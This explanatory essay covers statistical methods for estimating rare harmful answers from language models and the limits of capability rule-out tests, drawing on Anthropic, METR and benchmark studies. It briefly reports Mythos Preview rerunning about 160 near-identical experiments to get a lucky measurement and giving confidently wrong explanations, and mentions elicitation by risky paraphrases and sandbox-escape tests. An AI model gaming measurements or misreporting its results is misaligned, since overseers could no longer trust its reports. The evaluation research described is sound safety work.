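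An estimate of each request's elicitation probability is more useful for a release decision because it does not grow with the number of samples. But direct sampling needs many answers to estimate it precisely. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce this cost. The evaluator draws answers from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful answers are more common, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the tested model and q(x) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from k answers is

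(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

Suppose each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model, so that the total probability of harmful answers rises from 0.01% to 50%. About 250 of 500 draws from the proposal will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate will be close to 0.01%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be equally precise.

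The saving in practice is much smaller, because the weights differ from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and report that 500 weighted answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. When they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers with estimates from 10,000 directly sampled ones, most agreed closely.

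The comparison also has a floor, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers and there was nothing to compare the estimate with. This excluded 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The agreement therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about 0.01%, but provides little evidence about the method's much smaller estimates.

A sample can also miss a rare answer that carries a large weight. Suppose half of a request's elicitation probability comes from a kind of answer that the proposal produces once in 100,000 draws. About 99% of runs with 1,000 draws will miss it and give an estimate about half the true value, while the few that include it will give one far too high. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but a developer normally has only one run, and its estimate is more likely to be too low.

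Small changes in wording can matter more than either kind of sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimates shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.15% for the riskiest paraphrase. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, and the lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling. But when they sampled directly from paraphrases with high estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. A very low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the request safely.

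Importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both distributions, and Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internal weights. They tested only single-turn requests and models that do not reason at length before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, to sample from a version of the model's distribution that favours the rare behaviour. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments concern the readability of short stories, so they provide little evidence about harmful answers.

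### When the estimate itself is zero

When events are even rarer, a sample may contain no examples. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that a random input makes a small model choose a particular word or word fragment as its most likely output. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero.

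Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of inputs pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for nine levels, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but each step has a 10% chance. The method works on the model's internal activations instead of on text, and relies on a fitted approximation of how those activations vary. It avoids many zero estimates, but an error in the approximation can bias the result.

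Zeros also make it hard to compare estimators. If an estimate is zero, its error in orders of magnitude is infinite, however small the true probability. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This choice affects which estimator scores best. When the rule weighted both errors about equally, multilevel splitting did better in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. If the rule penalized underestimates much more, a method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities could do better.

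A developer deciding whether to release a model will usually want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, since an underestimate can hide a real danger. One older rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives a penalty of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. But an estimator that scores well because it tends to overestimate is not an upper bound, since it can still fall below the true rate with no guarantee on how often.

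### Forecasting the worst prompt from milder ones

A developer may know the elicitation probability of every test prompt, but users will send many more prompts, and some will be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues use the test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set, for example using 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest among 100,000.

The method begins by measuring p for each test prompt. The evaluator can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or calculate the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful sentence. The calculation takes little compute and can measure extremely small probabilities, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

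It then converts each p to an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

This removes both limits, since ψ goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to plus infinity as p approaches 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. But going from one in a million to one in ten billion lowers the score by only 0.51, so a small error in the score can mean an error of several orders of magnitude in a low probability.

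Next, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the estimated share S of prompts that score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth. A least-squares fit then gives the straight line

log S = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues offer intuition for why elicitation scores should behave this way, but they do not prove it.

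Finally, the evaluator extends the line to S = 1/n for a deployment of n prompts. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of e^(−e^(−ψ)). Suppose the line passes through ψ = −1.6 at one in 100 and ψ = −1.1 at one in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.7% and 5%. The score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts, so it reaches −0.1 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to have an elicitation probability of 33%, although no prompt in the test was much above 5%.

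The same line also gives the share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability, and helps estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

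In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models from 2024, two of them base models, on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler baseline.

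The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of its forecasts, while the baseline did so in 72%. This difference matters more for a release decision than the average error, since underestimates give developers false confidence. The new method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so most forecasts were close but some were far off.

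The baseline assumes that the elicitation scores follow a normal distribution and estimates its mean and standard deviation from all the test prompts. The forecast for the top one in 100,000 is then roughly the mean plus 4.3 standard deviations. This is the same shortcut as estimating a 99th percentile from a mean and a standard deviation, applied further out in the tail. The shortcut can still fail on an unbounded scale, because unbounded scores are not necessarily normal.

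The result does not show that asymmetry caused the baseline's errors. A normal distribution is thin-tailed as well as symmetric, and a symmetric distribution with heavier tails, such as the logistic, would appear as a straight line on the plot that Jones and colleagues use. The baseline also depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the new method uses only the ten riskiest.

The gap was wider for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a chosen probability. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the new method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. But the two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting measures that combined a model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. The average absolute error was 0.07 for the new method and 0.06 for the baseline.

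Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would also be the highest in deployment. They could not fit the normal baseline because too many prompts had no harmful answers among their samples. A measured p of zero has a score of minus infinity, so the mean is also minus infinity. Using only the ten highest scores avoids this floor as long as at least ten prompts lie above it.

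### Where the extrapolation fails

A line fitted to ten scores is noisy, so two test sets from the same population can give quite different forecasts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that a test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the scores follow a straight line. They did not add uncertainty estimates. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while real ones can involve billions of requests. They also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model's refusals.

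Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

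The forecast error has parts with different causes. One part is noise from the ranks of the highest scores. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. The highest score in a test usually lies further out in the tail than the method assumes, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high on average. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

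Curvature in the tail also causes forecast error. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line predicts as the number of prompts grows, and too high if they rise more slowly. Normal tails and tails with a fixed upper limit are both curved on this plot, so a proxy score that levels off before the most dangerous prompts can also distort the forecast.

The largest danger is a rare kind of prompt that the test does not contain. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusually effective attack, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about ten. The test scores may form a perfectly straight line even when these prompts are missing. No statistical method can correct for their absence using only the common prompts if the model's behaviour on those is unrelated to its behaviour on the rare ones.

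Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until forecasts from small samples of prompts match its behaviour on larger samples. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 on new tasks of the same kinds. Since the training can lower a model's measured risk without making it safer, they recommend checking the model afterwards with measurements not used in training. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it does not help with an attack that nobody has anticipated.

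Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to evaluation and the other 70% to deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and most requests probably had paraphrases in both.

### Proven lower bounds on harm

Importance sampling and extrapolation both give estimates, which can be too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a prompt elicits a harmful answer. They note that the lower Clopper-Pearson limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, and even then holds only with the chosen confidence.

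The method relies on a language model giving an exact probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. If two separate branches contain harmful answers and have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the total elicitation probability must be at least 0.0004, whatever the rest of the tree contains. A search program looks for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities to get this minimum. If the search misses some harmful branches, the minimum is lower but still valid.

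For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful answer. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 4.9%. For a request to Phi-4, the best lower bound was only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the upper Clopper-Pearson limits were between 25% and 28%. Limits that high imply a sample of only about a dozen complete answers, so the comparison reflects the tiny sample more than how well direct sampling works at a normal scale.

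A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit, but it cannot show that the model meets one. If the developer allows an elicitation probability of at most one in a million, the results for Llama-3.2-3B do not show whether the model meets that limit, because the true value could be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 5%. Proving an upper bound of 1% from the tree would require finding harmless answers that together account for 99% of the probability, which is rarely practical for long answers.

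Unless the developer restricts which tokens a language model can choose, the model gives every possible text some probability, so it would fail a rule that allowed no chance of a harmful answer. The developer has to set a limit above zero, based on how often users are likely to send requests that could draw such an answer and how much damage it could do. A model with a smaller proven lower bound on its probability of harm is not necessarily safer than another, because the search may have found fewer of its harmful answers.

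The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In three of the experiments, the checker flagged any answer that contained one of three listed terms, so it would count a refusal that mentioned one as harmful and miss a dangerous answer that used other words. The method also assumes that an answer that begins harmfully stays harmful however it continues, which is reasonable for dangerous instructions but less so for a false claim that the model corrects in the next sentence.

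## Capability thresholds when the test is saturated or too hard

A developer can also try to show that a model is unable to cause a certain kind of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model can't do it, it matters less how often the model would agree to try. The usual argument is called a rule-out and has two premises:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would score above a set line on this test.
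2. This model scored below the line.

A score below the threshold shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability if any model with that capability would score above it. This assumption is false when the test is harder than causing the harm itself, because a model could score zero and still be able to cause the harm. When the test is too easy, harmless models score above the threshold along with dangerous ones, so they have no low score to rule out the capability. Their high scores don't prove that they are dangerous either, because that would require that only a dangerous model could score so high.

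Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at an ability of θ = 0 on the logistic scale, and the rule is to clear any model that scores below 50%. If the test is too easy, with every question at a difficulty of −4, a model at the danger point scores 98%. Any model that is cleared is then well short of the danger point, but harmless models with abilities between −4 and 0 are not cleared. If the test is too hard, with every question at a difficulty of +4, a model at the danger point scores only 1.8%, and every model with an ability between 0 and 4 is wrongly cleared.

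Neither premise is ever certain, so it helps to state the argument in probabilities. The table shows three invented cases in which the developer starts out 10% sure that the model has the capability.

| Result | Chance of this result if capable | Chance if not capable | Probability of the capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the line on a well-placed test | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Above the line on a saturated test | 99% | 90% | 11% |
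| Zero on a test that is too hard | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |

The last two results give the developer almost no new evidence, so if it treats the score of zero as ruling out the capability, it will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Anthropic's lines for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 separates rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Most of the tests were rule-out tests because rule-in tests have a higher bar and usually involve trials with people.

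At the time, Anthropic gave each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined its safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 covered help for state weapons programmes and, in a separate set of tests, the ability to do AI research autonomously. The table gives some of the thresholds.

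| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| 42 hard software problems | More than 50% solved | 40% | 37% |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of trials with an F1 score above 80% | 33% | 28% |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.365 |

F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100%. The virology figures are for the best of five attempts, which makes high scores more likely.

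Neither Sonnet 4 nor Opus 4 scored low enough on virology to rule out the dangerous capability. Anthropic judged from its other evidence that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It could not decide whether Opus 4 had the capability, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Under that approach, a developer that cannot rule out a capability applies extra safeguards rather than leaving a possible danger unaddressed.

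Anthropic called the data task "saturated" once both models had crossed its threshold, although the median F1 score was only about 75%. In this sense, a test is saturated when it can no longer rule out a capability, even if scores are well below the maximum and the test can still separate the best models. Replacing such a test requires a new threshold as well as harder questions.

One of Anthropic's thresholds appears to have been impossible to reach. In a trial of bioweapons planning, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people helped by Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. But scores can't exceed 100%, so with a control group at 25% the uplift can't exceed 4. Anthropic also gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8.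 That was reachable if it means the assisted group's score, but not if it means the difference between the two groups, which could be at most 0.75. This problem did not affect the decision about Opus 4, because its uplift was close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive.

The low scores on research suite 2 are also weaker evidence than they look. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, higher than either new model, and Anthropic suggests this may be because it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. A model can score below the threshold because the testers did not get its best performance. The first premise then fails even if the test is no harder than the dangerous task.

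### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks, most of them from major developers' reports or widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated if nobody can reliably tell its top models apart and their scores are near the highest observed. By the paper's index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation.

The index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It first estimates a standard error for the difference:

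SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

Here n is the number of questions, and α is normally 0.5. The usual formula has α = 1, but Akhtar and colleagues reduce the effective number of questions so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. The index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

The saturation measure is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

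The index depends heavily on α. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the best model scores 99% and the fifth-best 97%. The index is 0.99 with α = 0, 0.72 (high saturation) with α = 0.5, and 0.00004 (very low) with α = 1. By the usual formula, the two models are 3.2 standard errors apart, enough for most statisticians to call them different. The default setting can therefore count a benchmark as saturated even when it separates its top models.

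Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity and found that the order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but most benchmarks moved between the five categories. Only 18% kept their category when α changed from 0.5 to 1, and 23% kept it when α changed from 0.5 to 0. When the best model was compared with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48% kept it. Most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. The figure of 29 is therefore a rough count, and the ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy.

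Near the ceiling, the standard error shrinks because s(1 − s) approaches zero. With 1,000 questions, the index for two models two points apart falls from 0.98 when they score 50% and 52% to 0.72 at 97% and 99%, and to 0.52 at 98% and 100%. This is reasonable for a measure of separation, since a two-point gap is easier to detect near the top, but it makes the benchmark look less saturated as scores approach the limit. If both models score 100%, the standard error is zero, as in the Wald interval, and Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

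Akhtar and colleagues' index uses the highest observed score as the ceiling instead of 100%, so five models stuck at 30% can get the same value as five models at 99%. They call the first case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The distinction is important for a rule-out because a test on which every model scores 30% may still have a usable threshold at 60%.

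Private test sets did not appear to protect benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes the test size, n.

The sample of 60 benchmarks provides little evidence about tests of dangerous capabilities, which developers often keep private. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the models have mastered the task. In slides about the study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe saturation on a flawed benchmark as the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about capability has been settled. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems.

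### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from software projects and runs automatic tests on its fixes. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

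The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. At least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, therefore had faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. The real ceiling is less certain, because a faulty test may accept one correct solution and reject another. A model can also pass such a test by reproducing a fix from its training data.

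Exposure to the test during training raises a model's score, so a score below the threshold is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill. But faulty tests lower scores, so a skilled model may fall below the threshold and be wrongly judged harmless.

Anthropic's hard software problems come from this benchmark. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review of Anthropic's report on that model, notes that the model solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems, just under the 50% line. If the tests for three of those problems rejected everything the model wrote, it solved 50.6% of the other 42, and its score no longer supports the rule-out. Nobody has shown that three of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI found most of the faults it reported among problems that models often fail, so three faulty problems among 45 hard ones would not be surprising.

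### When most of the tests stop ruling anything out

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, crossed the thresholds on most of the automated tests for autonomous research. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic stated that these tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic described in April 2026 but did not release generally, says the same of that model's results. The table shows some of these results. The hours are estimates of how long a human expert would need to get an equally good result.

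| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Tests passed by a new compiler | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

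The first row shows how much the second premise depends on the testing setup. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190×, which is below the 8-hour line of 200× and well below the 40-hour line. With an experimental scaffold (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), it reached 427×. A developer that tried only the standard tools would have recorded a result below both lines.

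For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the tasks scored between 0 and 1 from the suite's published results because they no longer separated recent models. It kept tasks with no maximum score, such as the speedups. These still show that Mythos Preview is better than its predecessors, but they no longer rule out that it could replace a researcher. A new threshold at 1,000× would need its own argument that a model able to replace a researcher would reach it, and the current model being below 1,000× does not support that claim.

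Crossing the old thresholds did not prove that Mythos Preview could replace researchers. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly and confidently gave wrong explanations. In one case, after it had finished optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Models do best on well-defined tasks with automatic scoring, so a model can score highly on all such tasks and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

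### A survey with a floor of its own

Most of the tests for Opus 4.6 were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

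METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the wider risk assessment that Anthropic published in the same month. The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero.

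The survey's scale clipped low estimates, so it could not distinguish sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance from sixteen who saw none. Its results therefore could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. A better scale would help more than additional respondents, because more answers in the same broad category would not show where in that range people's estimates lie.

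METR had other objections. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would be used to rule ASL-4 in or out. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results downwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own trials with software developers.

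METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Its judgement supports Anthropic's decision on this model, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

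Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 at ASL-3 but that its process is breaking down. He argues that whether something is more than 50% likely is the wrong question to ask staff, because a developer has not ruled out a capability if a researcher sees a 10% chance that the model has it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers the release decision contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thinks that policy would probably have required the company to pause development.

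Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone" rather than claiming to have clearly ruled out the research capability, and it expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. A year earlier, when it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities in Opus 4, it had added the next level of safeguards. For Opus 4.6, it kept the existing level, relying on staff opinion because the automatic tests could no longer rule out the research capability. The critics object mostly to this change in its default response to uncertainty. A company that expects its tests to saturate can decide how it will respond before it has a finished model to sell.

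The third version of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, no longer uses safety levels as capability thresholds. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on rule-outs and more on an overall assessment of risk. The new approach describes Anthropic's actual reasoning more accurately, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for checking its decisions.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic did not follow up with them. It gave more weight to the trend in a combined capability index and to its own extensive daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model, and admits that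 the basis for it is hard to show to outsiders.

External checks are not yet routine. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### A perfect score in cybersecurity

Cybench consists of 40 security challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

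How a developer counts successes affects how soon a test saturates. For Opus 4, Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. By that rule, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would score about 96% on challenges of that difficulty. This is a sensible measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but it makes the test saturate sooner. Mythos Preview's result is more impressive because every attempt succeeded.

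Harder tests showed large differences between models after Cybench was saturated. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce known weaknesses in real software across 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned weaknesses into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this task a formal test, and Mythos Preview did far better.

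Mythos Preview could not carry out every attack, despite its perfect score on Cybench. External testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial system within its limits, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. No one could have predicted either the success or the failures from the Cybench score.

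Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic says its policy did not require the restriction. It therefore based the decision on direct evidence of the dangerous capability and did not need a test score to cross a threshold.

### Beyond the longest task

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. To find the time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and reads off where the curve falls to 50%. The scale has no upper limit, but the tasks only go up to a certain length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. By May 2026, METR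 considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the slope of the curve. Suppose a model completes 75% of 16-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, its time horizon is about 57 hours. If they fall by 0.3, it is about 200 hours, and if they fall by 0.15, about 2,600. A few results on the longest tasks can easily change the estimated slope by that much.

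The uncertainty is lopsided because the tasks the model completed set a lower limit, but nothing in the data sets an upper one. In one estimate from June 2026, METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, with the top almost 900 times the bottom. METR did not consider its figures for this model robust.

An interval of 13 to 11,400 hours can still support a decision in one direction. If a policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours, the lower end of 13 would be a good reason to apply them. If the threshold were 40 hours, the result would be inconclusive, and a developer could not rule out that the model exceeds any threshold below 11,400 hours. A developer who compared only a single best estimate with the threshold could not tell a conclusive result from an inconclusive one.

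### A test harder than the danger

ARC-AGI-3 shows how misleading a floor effect can be. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. At its release, Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models, at 0.5%.

The same model had already sped up a program for AI chips by 427×, a result that Anthropic said would take an expert more than 40 hours. If a regulator had assumed that a model able to automate difficult engineering would score at least 10% on ARC-AGI-3, and had set the threshold there, every leading model at the time would have fallen below it. The foundation did not propose such a rule, since ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning and not any specific danger. But the example shows that a task can be easy for people and almost impossible for a model that does skilled work in other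 areas, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to where to set a threshold.

Scores near the floor also give little warning of change. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The difference between scores of 0.4% and 0.5% in March would not have helped anyone forecast these results. A low score may mean that a model is far from solving the tasks, or that it is missing one component that the next version will have.

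On the day it reported 62.7%, the foundation also reported 99.9% for the same model with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The second harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one for comparing models. The higher figure is more relevant for a rule-out, because the first premise is about what a dangerous model could do with the best tools its users might have. A threshold of 80% would have cleared GPT-6 Astra with the first harness but not with the second.

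A rule-out test works best when its difficulty is slightly below the danger point, so that a dangerous model would score well and most harmless ones would not. As models improve, developers need more tests at that difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in the working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume that the cost of writing questions that still separate the leading models rises faster and faster, because few experts can write them. If so, developers will be tempted to keep using old tests after models reach their ceiling, or to use any very hard test available, even if it has little to do with the danger.

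### Whether the rules use a tail quantile

None of the rules described here limits an extreme percentile, such as the 99th percentile of harm. The closest is the one for Anthropic's Opus 4 data task. Its threshold, 20% of trials scoring above 80% F1, is equivalent to a limit of 80% on the 80th percentile of F1. That is not far into the tail, but 46 trials could not have supported a limit much further out, because the highest of 46 scores is a 95% upper confidence bound only for the 94th percentile. The same bound for the 99th percentile takes 299 trials, which is expensive when a model works for hours on each one.

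Anthropic used a similar rule when experts judged whether Mythos Preview could help create new biological weapons. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated the result as a meaningful signal if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. None did, and the median was 2. This rule can be triggered because it counts ratings at the cap, whereas a limit set above the cap cannot be. But with 13 experts, four could give the top rating without triggering it, even if those four knew the most about the relevant step.

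Anthropic's main figures for harmful answers are averages. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% (±0.30 points) of clearly harmful requests, and Sonnet 3.7 to 98.96%. Opus 4 therefore gave harmful answers about one and a half times as often, though the scores look almost equal this close to the ceiling. With ASL-3 safeguards, Opus 4 reached 98.76%. The grader recorded whether each answer was harmful, so these percentages don't show how severe the worst ones were.

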